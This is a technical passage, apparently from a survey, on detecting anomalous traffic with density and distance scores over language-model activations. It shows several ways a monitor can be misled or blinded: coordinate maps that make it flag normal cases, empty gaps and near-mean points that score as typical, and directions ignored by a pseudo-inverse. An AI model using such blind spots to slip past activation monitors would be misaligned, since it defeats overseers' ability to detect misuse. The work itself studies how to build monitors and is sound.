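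A second construction gives each point any density one likes. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, keep the first $d-1$ coordinates, and replace the last one:

$$z_d = \int_0^{x_d} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}\,dt$$

This map expands volume by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)$ divided by that factor, which is $s(x)$. Le Lan and Dinh use it to make a monitor flag the wrong cases. They take a ball of normal points with total probability $\alpha$ below one half, and set $s$ to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside. The log density is then −2.3 inside and 0 outside, and its average, $-2.3\alpha$, is closer to 0 than to −2.3. With suitable thresholds, both kinds of monitor flag the ball of normal points and accept everything else, including the real anomalies.

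Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, this can happen even if the new coordinates must follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. Within an evenly filled region, they rotate points around a centre by an angle that depends on each point's distance from it. Two chosen points on opposite sides of the centre make a half turn and trade places, while points beyond a certain distance stay put. The rotation preserves volume, so the region remains evenly filled. Combined with the map to the unit cube, it can swap a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution and its entropy unchanged.

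The swap rules out much more than density methods. Suppose a rule uses only the distribution of normal data and satisfies the principle. The swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so the rule must flag the same region before and after, and the two swapped points must get the same verdict. Such a swap exists for any two interior points, so the rule must flag all of them or none. It therefore cannot accept 95% of normal cases and reject the rest. A designer must either tolerate some dependence on coordinates or give the monitor information beyond the reference distribution.

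### The case for privileged coordinates

Some dependence on coordinates is tolerable if certain coordinates are better than others. Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely design input features to mislead density methods. Their principle also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a detector has to generalise from its examples to nearby cases, and the coordinates determine which cases are nearby. For example, the positive results of Garov and Chaudhuri assume a minimum distance between normal and anomalous data or a smooth density, and a reversible change of coordinates can destroy either property.

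Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that coordinates are good if anomalies are spread evenly over the space. The anomaly density $q$ is then constant, so the optimal score $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of normal data, ranks cases exactly as low density does. Järve et al. conjecture that such coordinates always exist. Le Lan and Dinh's first construction can supply them if a designer applies it to the anomalies instead of the normal data, since the density of normal data in the new coordinates is then $p(x)/q(x)$. But this requires knowing the distribution of anomalies.

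A designer without that knowledge can only try coordinates that seem promising. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the model's log density distinguished it from similar image collections with an average AUROC of 0.87, and from more distant ones with 0.92. The best of six established detectors scored 0.91 and 0.93. With 200 classes of ImageNet photographs as normal data, the diffusion model scored only 0.52 and 0.64, while a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.71 and 0.77. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for that data. Learned features can be much better coordinates than pixels, but density in them is not automatically reliable.

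### Rotations, units and layers

An affine map multiplies each activation by a matrix $A$ and adds a fixed vector. If the map is reversible, it expands volume by the same factor everywhere:

$$\log p_Z(z) = \log p_X(x) - \log|\det A|, \qquad h(Z) = h(X) + \log|\det A|$$

An invertible linear change of coordinates shifts every log density by the same amount, so the ranking of cases stays the same. The entropy shifts by that amount in the opposite direction, so the typical set still contains the same cases. A rotation leaves the log densities unchanged because its determinant has absolute value 1. Storing activations in units a tenth as large multiplies every coordinate by 10, which at width 4,096 lowers every log density by 9,431 nats. An old threshold would then flag all traffic, but one recalculated from the trusted data would flag the same cases as before the change.

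In many transformers, an engineer can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's outputs by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This works because these models apply RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size, before a layer reads the residual stream. As *ARO* (2026) explains, rotating a vector before normalising it gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the learned gains in the normalisation step, one per coordinate, favour particular axes, so the engineer first has to merge them into the neighbouring matrices.

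Separate training runs seem to produce activation spaces with unrelated rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, failed when transferred between copies. After a single rotation, it accounted for 85–99% of the variance in the other copy's activations. A density model would presumably need the same correction to work on another copy.

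According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), training gives some coordinates within a model systematically different statistics from the rest. The exact density reflects these differences under any rotation of the coordinates, but a simplified density model may not. For example, a Gaussian that ignores correlations between coordinates can rank the same activations differently after a rotation.

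Moving the monitor to another layer changes the coordinates nonlinearly. Attention and the feed-forward network add different amounts to different vectors, so the expansion factor varies from input to input. (Attention also mixes in earlier positions, so the formula applies only to the vectors at all positions together.) In high dimension, even small variations in this factor can change the log density a lot. Suppose a layer stretches the region around legal questions by 1% more in every direction than the region around coding questions. The log density of legal questions then falls by $4{,}096 \times \log 1.01$, or about 41 nats, relative to that of coding questions. This is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the log density across all normal cases, which is 45 nats for a standard Gaussian. Two monitors at neighbouring layers could therefore disagree about which cases are rare,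 even if both had perfect densities.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes measurements that split the change between layers into a rigid rotation and a remainder. Only the nonlinear part of the change can alter how a density monitor ranks cases, so the rotation and any other affine part are harmless.

The architecture gives some reason to prefer a layer's own coordinates to an arbitrary warping of them. Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so straight lines and flat subspaces in the stream matter to the model's computation. This argument supports a family of coordinates at each layer, related by affine maps, but it gives no reason to choose one of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B over another.

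### What a density over activations describes

Strictly speaking, activations have no density in any coordinates. A model with fixed weights computes its activations deterministically from the text, and the number of possible texts is finite because the vocabulary and context length are finite. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{5100}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. The exact reference distribution therefore puts some probability on the activation of each possible text and none anywhere else.

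Different texts almost never share a lump. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, a standard transformer gives every text a different final-layer activation at its last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts. Random initial weights therefore miss the zero-volume set with probability 1, and so do trained weights, because gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into that set.

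They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match in any model. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) also found no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits, though rounding to 4 bits produced a few.

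The theorem is about real numbers, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that actual activations have finite precision. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Texts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber these values, so some must share an activation, but the chance of coming across such a pair is negligible.

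If each text has its own activation, the exact probability of an activation is the probability of its text. Given the full text, that probability is 1. Given everything except the latest token, there is one possible activation for each token in the vocabulary, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that these are almost surely distinct as well. When the model itself chose the token, the activation's surprise equals the token's surprise. A conditional typicality test on exact activations would then be the same test that Mudireddy and colleagues ran on text, which compares log perplexity with average entropy. The one-to-one match also creates a privacy risk, because a service that stores activations for its monitor is in effect storing its users' text. Nikolaou and colleagues used the match to recover 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations.

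To get a density, a designer has to blur the lumps. One way is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate:

$$p_\sigma(h) = \sum_{\text{texts } s} P(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(h;\, h(s),\, \sigma^2 I\big)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the activation for text $s$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density centred on $h(s)$. Diffusion models add Gaussian noise at many levels.

The amount of noise, $\sigma$, determines what the density measures. If $\sigma$ is small enough, each lump stays separate, and the log density of a text's activation is $\log P(s)$ plus a constant. The monitor then ranks texts by the probability of their exact wording, which can be a poor guide to how common a request is. Suppose 1% of users ask for the same recipe in a million equally common wordings, while one user in a million sends a particular fixed string. Each wording of the recipe request has probability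 $10^{-8}$ and the fixed string has $10^{-6}$, so the string has a hundred times the density and ranks as more normal. If $\sigma$ is very large, the log density is approximately a constant minus $\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the average activation, and the monitor ranks texts by distance from the average. Useful values of $\sigma$ lie in between, where activations for similar requests merge but those for different requests do not.

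Smoothing also makes density less robust to affine maps. Noise that is equal in every direction stays equal after a rotation, but not after rescaling only one coordinate. Noise that is equal in every direction at one layer also becomes unequal at the next.

The choice of smoothing also affects the dispute about disjoint supports. If no text belongs to both the normal and the anomalous set, the exact activations have disjoint supports, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assumed for images. Any Gaussian smoothing makes both densities positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about adding slight noise to images.

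### Choosing a reference measure

The ratio in the particle-physics example kept its AUROC because it compared two densities in the same coordinates. Defining the typical set by a ratio also makes the designer's assumption about anomalies explicit. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs to a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) explains that Bishop treated the task as a choice between the density of normal data and a second density for novel data, and suggested a constant for the second. Flagging low density is therefore a ratio test that assumes anomalies are spread uniformly. This assumption changes with the layer being monitored, because a density that is constant at one layer is generally not constant at the next.

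Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, build the second distribution into the definition. Let $Q$ be the distribution of normal data and $\mu$ a reference measure that the designer chooses. The density of $Q$ relative to $\mu$ is

$$h_\mu(x) = \frac{dQ}{d\mu}(x)$$

and a case is anomalous if $h_\mu(x) \leq \rho$. When both distributions have ordinary densities, $h_\mu$ is their ratio, so no reversible change of coordinates affects it. With $\rho = 0.01$, the monitor flags cases that are at least 100 times as common under $\mu$ as in normal traffic. The same repair works for the typical set: the average of $\log h_\mu(X)$ over normal data is the divergence $D(Q\,\|\,\mu)$, and a case is typical if its own value is close to that average.

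A high-density monitor always has a reference measure, whether or not anyone has named it. Scoring density in coordinates $z = f(x)$ is equivalent to using a reference measure whose density in the original coordinates is the expansion factor $|\det \partial f/\partial x|$. Choosing a layer therefore means choosing a reference measure. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly assume a uniform measure, and *FLatS* (2023) makes the same criticism of detectors based on distances between network features. Other scores can imply stranger assumptions. Zhang and Wischik work out what distribution of anomalies would justify flagging inputs that leave a classifier unsure of the label. Its density is proportional to $e^{H(x)}p(x)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted labels, and they know of no work on what such data would look like.

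Steinwart and colleagues also show that an ordinary classifier can learn the rule. Label the trusted data normal and samples from $\mu$ anomalous, and give the normal class weight $1/(1+\rho)$ and the other class the rest. The probability that a case is normal then exceeds one half exactly when $h_\mu(x) > \rho$. The classifier's weighted error,

$$\frac{Q(\text{flagged}) + \rho\,\mu(\text{accepted})}{1+\rho},$$

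can be estimated from held-out normal data and fresh samples from $\mu$, so a designer can compare monitors without having any real anomalies. A monitor that does well by this measure is good at rejecting samples from $\mu$, which may not resemble the misbehaviour of interest.

A uniform measure is a poor choice for training such a classifier in high dimension. Suppose normal activations follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and $\mu$ is uniform on a cube that extends from −5 to 5 in every coordinate. Normal activations then have lengths near 64, and samples from the cube have lengths near 185. Spheres of radius 70 and 175 both separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the samples barely constrain where the classifier places its boundary.

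A language-model service could use more informative references:

| Reference measure | Cases flagged | Cases likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over one layer's activations | Anything with low density in that layer's coordinates | Anomalies in dense regions |
| Activations on general web text | Requests much more common on the web than on the service | Misuse that resembles the service's own traffic |
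| Activations on known attacks | Requests that resemble those attacks | New kinds of attack |

Under the second of these, rarity alone no longer sets off an alarm. If questions about how to decline a noun in Old Church Slavonic are equally rare on the service and in the web text, say one in ten million, the ratio is 1 and the monitor accepts them. But a harmless topic sets off an alarm if it is common on the web and nearly absent from the service.

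If normal and reference activations both come from running the same model on text, the exact ratio is $Q(s)/\mu(s)$, the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two sources. A perfect text monitor could therefore compute the same score. Activations help only to the extent that a classifier with limited data learns the ratio more easily from them than from the text, because the model has already placed similar requests near each other.

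## The typical set under a Gaussian fit to activations

The simplest density to fit to activations is a Gaussian. It needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and its ranking of cases stays the same under any reversible affine change of coordinates. Its typical set consists of the points whose distance from the mean falls within a certain range. Real activations depart from the Gaussian shape in several ways, some large enough to make that range useless.

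### From log density to distance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The Gaussian log density is

$$\log f(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2(x), \qquad D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The determinant term is the same for every case, so flagging low density is the same as flagging large $D$. The entropy is $h = \frac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma) + \frac{d}{2}$, and subtracting it from the surprise leaves

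$$-\log f(x) - h = \frac{D^2(x) - d}{2}$$

Shannon's typical set, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ nats per coordinate, is therefore the band $|D^2(x) - d| \leq 2d\varepsilon$. For Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, this band is the thin shell described earlier, and 95% of cases have squared distances between 3,919 and 4,273. Most detectors flag only large distances, so for the same 5% false positive rate their threshold is about 4,245.

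A detector without a lower limit on distance misses anomalies close to the mean. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains that in image classifiers, images of a single flat colour often produce small feature vectors, which get small distances and pass as normal. The two-sided band can catch such cases, but its upper limit is slightly looser, and it still accepts a vector at a typical distance in an implausible direction. Both versions are poor at detecting a modest shift along one direction. The shift of five standard deviations discussed earlier adds only 25 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 90.

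Splitting the distance by direction shows why. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them, then

$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term averages 1 on normal data, so a direction in which activations barely vary counts as much as the one in which they vary most. The random variation adds up over thousands of directions.

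### One Gaussian fitted to two shells

In the earlier mixture, half of the activations follow a standard Gaussian and half have twice the standard deviation, so they form shells at radii 64 and 128. The overall variance of each coordinate is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$, so the fitted Gaussian has a single shell at radius $\sqrt{2.5 \times 4{,}096}$, or about 101, where there are no activations.

Squared distances under the fit are about 1,638 on the inner shell and 6,554 on the outer one. Both are 27 predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean of 4,096. With thresholds taken from the Gaussian formula, the two-sided band flags all normal traffic and the one-sided detector flags half of it.

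Only the spread of the distances reveals the two shells, and two routine checks would miss them. The average squared distance is exactly 4,096 for any distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, because the average of $D^2$ is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$. A histogram of any one coordinate has a single smooth peak with somewhat heavy tails, and its kurtosis is 4.1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

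Setting the threshold on held-out normal data lowers the false alarm rate to 5%, but the region still includes abnormal activations. The one-sided threshold rises to about 6,740, so the activation of a token from the inner group can double in length before it sets off an alarm. An activation in the empty gap at radius 101 has a squared distance of 4,096, so it looks perfectly typical.

### Lengths and massive activations

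The length of real activations depends heavily on the layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the residual stream at five layers in each of three models, and the mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. A designer therefore needs a separate fit for each layer.

Evidence that activation lengths within a layer concentrate in a thin shell is mixed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports this concentration across the models it tests. It gives the normalisation of activations at every layer as one reason to expect this. In most current models, though, normalisation changes only the copy that a layer takes as input and not the running sum. The measurements also come from structured sets of prompts, which are more uniform than a service's traffic.

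A few tokens lie far outside any such shell. Researchers noticed in 2021 that certain coordinates in GPT-2 take extremely large values, which later work named massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these values occur in a few tokens and coordinates, and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. They appear abruptly in one or two early layers and stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them by adding nearly equal values of opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they arise in the seventh and disappear in the last two. A monitor in the middle of the model, where probes are often placed, would read activations that include them.

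The feed-forward network produces the spikes by multiplying pairs of linear projections of its input $h$. In the layers where spikes arise, both projections align with the same direction $s$, so the output in the affected coordinates is roughly $\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda$. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's activation grows to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the other tokens' activations and points in nearly the same direction whatever the input text.

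One such token can spoil a covariance estimate. Suppose a coordinate's standard deviation is ordinarily 1, but one token in a thousand has the value 1,000 there. The coordinate's variance rises to about 1,000. A deviation of 10 in an ordinary token then adds about 0.1 to that token's squared distance instead of 100. The spike adds about 1,000 to its token's squared distance, or 11 standard deviations of the squared distance, so every response triggers an alarm at its first token.

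The simplest remedy is to leave the first position out of both the fit and the monitoring. This loses little, because attention looks only backwards, so the first token's activation can't depend on anything that follows. Spikes on other tokens need separate treatment, and it would be risky to assume that future models won't have them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate protected channel for the answer, and the models rebuilt the same outlier inside it. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalises, without making it a worse language model. Massive activations are therefore avoidable, but a designer usually has to monitor an existing model.

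### Shape, clusters and dimension

Two sets of measurements seem to disagree on whether the remaining activations are Gaussian. In *RDQ* (2026), at least 26 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a standard test of normality, and one layer has two separate peaks. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden states that enter the feed-forward step as single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. Both can be right, since a formal test with enough data rejects normality for even slight departures. Neither shows whether a Gaussian fit is good enough for a monitor, because both compare one-dimensional distributions, and the two-shell example looks nearly Gaussian in every coordinate.

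Activations form clusters when several coordinates are measured together. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) studies the last-word activations in samples of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun. In the early and middle layers, almost all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from the same noun in other contexts. In the final layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the samples with the most varied vocabulary, still far above chance.

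Other clusters follow topics. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted up to 32,000 Gaussians at once to 100 million activations from a single layer. Some Gaussians were narrow and covered one word, such as "National", in varying contexts, while others were broad and covered a theme such as films. As the number of Gaussians grew, Gemma-2-2B had more of the narrow kind, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed mostly broad, so the right grouping seems to depend on the model.

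How evenly the variance is spread across directions can also change from one layer to the next. Early work on language models found that their activations are anisotropic, meaning that most of the variance lies along a few directions. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) measured this across the layers of five models answering multiple-choice questions. The variance became steadily more even up to a layer past the early part of the network, then became concentrated in fewer directions at the next layer, as the activations split into groups by answer. In Qwen3-8B, on one set of easy science questions, the match between automatically found clusters and the correct answers rose from 0.16 to 0.88 between two adjacent layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

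A single Gaussian fits clustered activations poorly because it treats the space between clusters as normal. Suppose two clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, are centered 10 units either side of the mean along one direction. The variance along that direction is 101, so the direction adds about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical cluster member and 0 to that of a point halfway between the clusters. The fit therefore rates the midpoint as the most normal position along that direction, even though few activations lie there. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a difference of 1 hardly affects the total score.

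Activations also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. A common estimator of intrinsic dimension uses the ratio $r$ of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a $k$-dimensional surface, the chance that $r$ exceeds $t$ is $t^{-k}$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r_i}$$

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that the estimated dimension peaks at around 20 in six small models, or 1–3% of their width. A dimension that low would help the methods that need nearby examples, but the estimate depends on what one samples. Osman and colleagues first found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions, but the order reversed when they matched the two groups at 25 words and 400 examples of each word. As the number of examples per word grows,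 a point's neighbours change from other words to other uses of the same word, so the estimate shifts from describing the vocabulary to describing how one word varies with context.

Activations can have low intrinsic dimension and still need many principal directions to describe them. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), local dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while the overall covariance spread over more directions. Similarly, each patch of a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but the crumpled ball fills three dimensions. A covariance matrix describes the ball, so a monitor that relies on it can't flag a point that lies inside the ball but off the paper.

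### Estimating the covariance

Even if activations were exactly Gaussian, the designer would still have to estimate $\Sigma$. With $n$ trusted points and $n \leq d$, the sample covariance $S$ has rank at most $n-1$, so it has no inverse. One workaround is to use the pseudo-inverse $S^+$, which inverts $S$ along the directions the sample spans and ignores the others. Johnston and colleagues had few examples relative to the dimension, so they did something equivalent in their likelihood-ratio detector, projecting the activations onto the directions with non-zero variance.

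The pseudo-inverse has a surprising consequence. Stack the centred trusted activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that $S = X^\top X/(n-1)$. The squared distance of training point $i$ is then

$$D_i^2 = (n-1)\big[X(X^\top X)^+X^\top\big]_{ii} = (n-1)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}$$

The bracketed matrix is a projection. If the points are in general position, it projects onto the subspace orthogonal to the all-ones vector, so all its diagonal entries equal $1 - 1/n$. Every training point is therefore at exactly the same distance, whatever the data look like. With 1,000 points, that distance is 998. Because the distances are all equal, they contain no information about where to put a threshold.

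The table gives expected squared distances for standard Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions.

| Trusted points | Training points | New normal points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 998 | 323 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,196 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 4,113 |

With 1,000 points, new normal cases score as more normal than the training data, because about three quarters of each new vector's squared length lies in directions that the pseudo-inverse ignores. Any anomaly confined to those directions goes undetected. With 8,192 points, $S$ has an inverse but underestimates the variance in many directions, so new normal cases have twice the distance of the training data. With 100,000 points, the Gaussian formula's threshold for flagging 5% of normal cases still flags more than half of them. Tokens from the same conversation resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens provide less information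 than 100,000 independent points. Thresholds have to be set on held-out data, preferably whole conversations that were not used in the fit.

Held-out data corrects the threshold but not the covariance. The usual repair for that is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)S + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{d}\,I$$

Every direction now has some variance, including those the sample never covered, so a deviation in any direction raises the distance. A designer can choose $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to maximise the log density of held-out data. However, rescaling a single coordinate now changes the distance, because the identity term adds the same variance to every coordinate regardless of its units. The $\gamma$ that best fits held-out data also may not be the best one for detecting anomalies. Li and colleagues improved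 detection with less accurate covariances that they had moved towards the identity.

Shafran and colleagues reduce the number of parameters in another way, by giving each Gaussian a covariance of $WW^\top + \Psi$, where $W$ has 10 columns and $\Psi$ is diagonal. At width 4,096, each covariance has about 45,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix.

### Variants of the distance

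If the trusted data fall into known classes, a detector can measure the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which all classes share. This is the standard version for image classifiers. In a language model, activations cluster around words, so the current token could serve as the class. Llama 3.1's vocabulary would then require 128,000 means of 4,096 numbers each, about half a billion numbers in all, and many tokens are too rare to estimate their means well.

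The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c) - (x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0)$$

It is a likelihood ratio in which the overall Gaussian is the background model. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two covariances agree and their contributions cancel, which is meant to remove directions that carry no information about class. In early trials, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified version performed worse than the plain distance on their fine-tuned language models.

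Müller and Hein's method divides each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune. To test the Gaussian fit, Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to an image classifier's features and compared the samples' lengths with those of the real features. The real lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them, which was their reason for normalising. On 44 classifiers, with thresholds that flag 5% of normal images, normalising cut the average share of anomalies missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. One of the few classifiers it did not help already had lengths close to the Gaussian prediction, which supports the explanation that the mismatch in lengths was hurting detection.

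This line of work includes no comparable test on language-model activations, but the transformer architecture gives a reason to expect some benefit from normalising them. Layers take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, so an activation's length affects the computation less directly than its direction does. However, a monitor on normalised activations can't detect an abnormal length.

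Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the Gaussian altogether. The simplest scores a case by its distance to the $k$-th closest trusted point. The local outlier factor compares this with how crowded the neighbours' own surroundings are. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ trusted points nearest to $x$, and let $\delta_k(o)$ be the distance from a trusted point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The local density around $x$ is

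$$\rho_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\big(\delta_k(o),\,\lVert x-o\rVert\big)\right)^{-1}$$

and the local outlier factor is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around $x$:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

It is near 1 for a point as crowded as its neighbours and larger for an isolated one.

Statistical depth ranks points by how central they are. Halfspace depth, for example, is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through the point:

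$$\text{depth}(x) = \min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}P(u\cdot X\geq u\cdot x)$$

The centre is the deepest point by design, so a depth detector can't flag it. Halfspace depth also needs more samples than dimensions. With $n \leq d$, a hyperplane can separate almost any new point from the whole sample, so the point gets depth zero.

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, use the cheapest definition of all. For each neuron $i$ they record the interval between a low and a high quantile of its activation $a_i$ on normal data. The score is the number of neurons outside their intervals:

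$$s(x) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[a_i(x)\notin[Q_i(\sigma),\,Q_i(1-\sigma)]\big]$$

With $\sigma$ at 1% and 4,096 neurons, a normal case averages about 82 violations. Each neuron's interval requires two numbers, and a rare spike in the trusted data barely moves it. On twelve collections of tabular data, the method averaged an AUROC of at least 0.79, against 0.76 for the best alternative. Its AUROC for detecting gunshots among city sounds was 0.91. With an image transformer, it distinguished astronomical pictures from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.96 using neurons inside the feed-forward step and 0.91 using the output of whole layers. Because the method judges each coordinate separately, its results depend on the choice of axes, and individual neurons may be better axes than those of the residual stream.

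Hinkamp and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. Their networks detected anomalies well even before training, so much of the signal may come from gross differences between inputs. The score ignores how neurons vary together, so it can miss a case that is within range on every neuron but combines values that never otherwise occur together.

The two-shell example shows how these scores compare on the same data. The distances to neighbours are approximate.

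| Score | Inner shell (normal) | Outer shell (normal) | Empty gap, radius 101 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1,638 | 6,554 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Same, on normalised vectors | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | undefined |
| Distance to near neighbours | 90 | 143 | 120 | 64 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Neurons out of range ($\sigma$ = 1%) | 0 | 164 | 38 | 0 |

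Every score that varies gives the empty gap values between those of the two normal groups. The neighbour methods do no better because two points on the outer shell are about 181 apart, further than either is from the inner shell. All the near neighbours of an outer point are therefore inner points, so the outer point looks isolated. The centre is closer to the inner points than they are to one another. A designer could exclude the gap by accepting two separate ranges of scores instead of one, but only after noticing that the scores form two groups.

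The example is harsher than real data in one respect. Its coordinates are all independent, whereas activations that vary locally in about 20 directions have close neighbours.

### Distance and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that distance in feature space measures the wrong thing. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but distance shows only whether the input's features are far from the usual ones. An input from a different distribution can have features close to the usual ones, and an input from the same distribution can have features far from them.

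A network may not represent the difference between normal and anomalous inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where chance is 0.5.

The Mahalanobis distance can miss an anomaly because the network doesn't represent how it differs from normal inputs, or because variation in other directions obscures the difference. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier on their labelled features from normal and anomalous images. They treated its accuracy as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. Then they computed the Mahalanobis distance using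 only the principal directions that worked best for the anomalies in question, keeping between 32 and 256 directions. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, and for the two transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is supposed to discount uninformative directions, gave these transformers little or no improvement.

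The way squared distances add up explains this kind of effect. If the detector keeps $k$ directions, including the one with the same shift of five standard deviations, the shift adds 25 to the squared distance on average, whatever the value of $k$, but the random variation grows as $\sqrt{2k}$.

| Directions kept | AUROC for the shift |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 0.95 |

Nobody can choose those 32 directions from normal data alone, and Li and colleagues' earlier test showed that directions chosen for one kind of anomaly transfer poorly to others.

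The linear classifier does not set a true upper bound on performance, though. If anomalies have the same mean as normal data and half the spread, no linear classifier can separate them, but a test on distance does so almost perfectly. Nearly all the experiments also use image classifiers, which learn only what separates their classes. A language model is trained to predict every kind of text, which should lead it to represent many more distinctions, so the case of the dogs among the cats should be rarer. The problem of irrelevant directions probably applies fully to language models, because a model that represents more distinctions has more directions that are irrelevant to any particular one.

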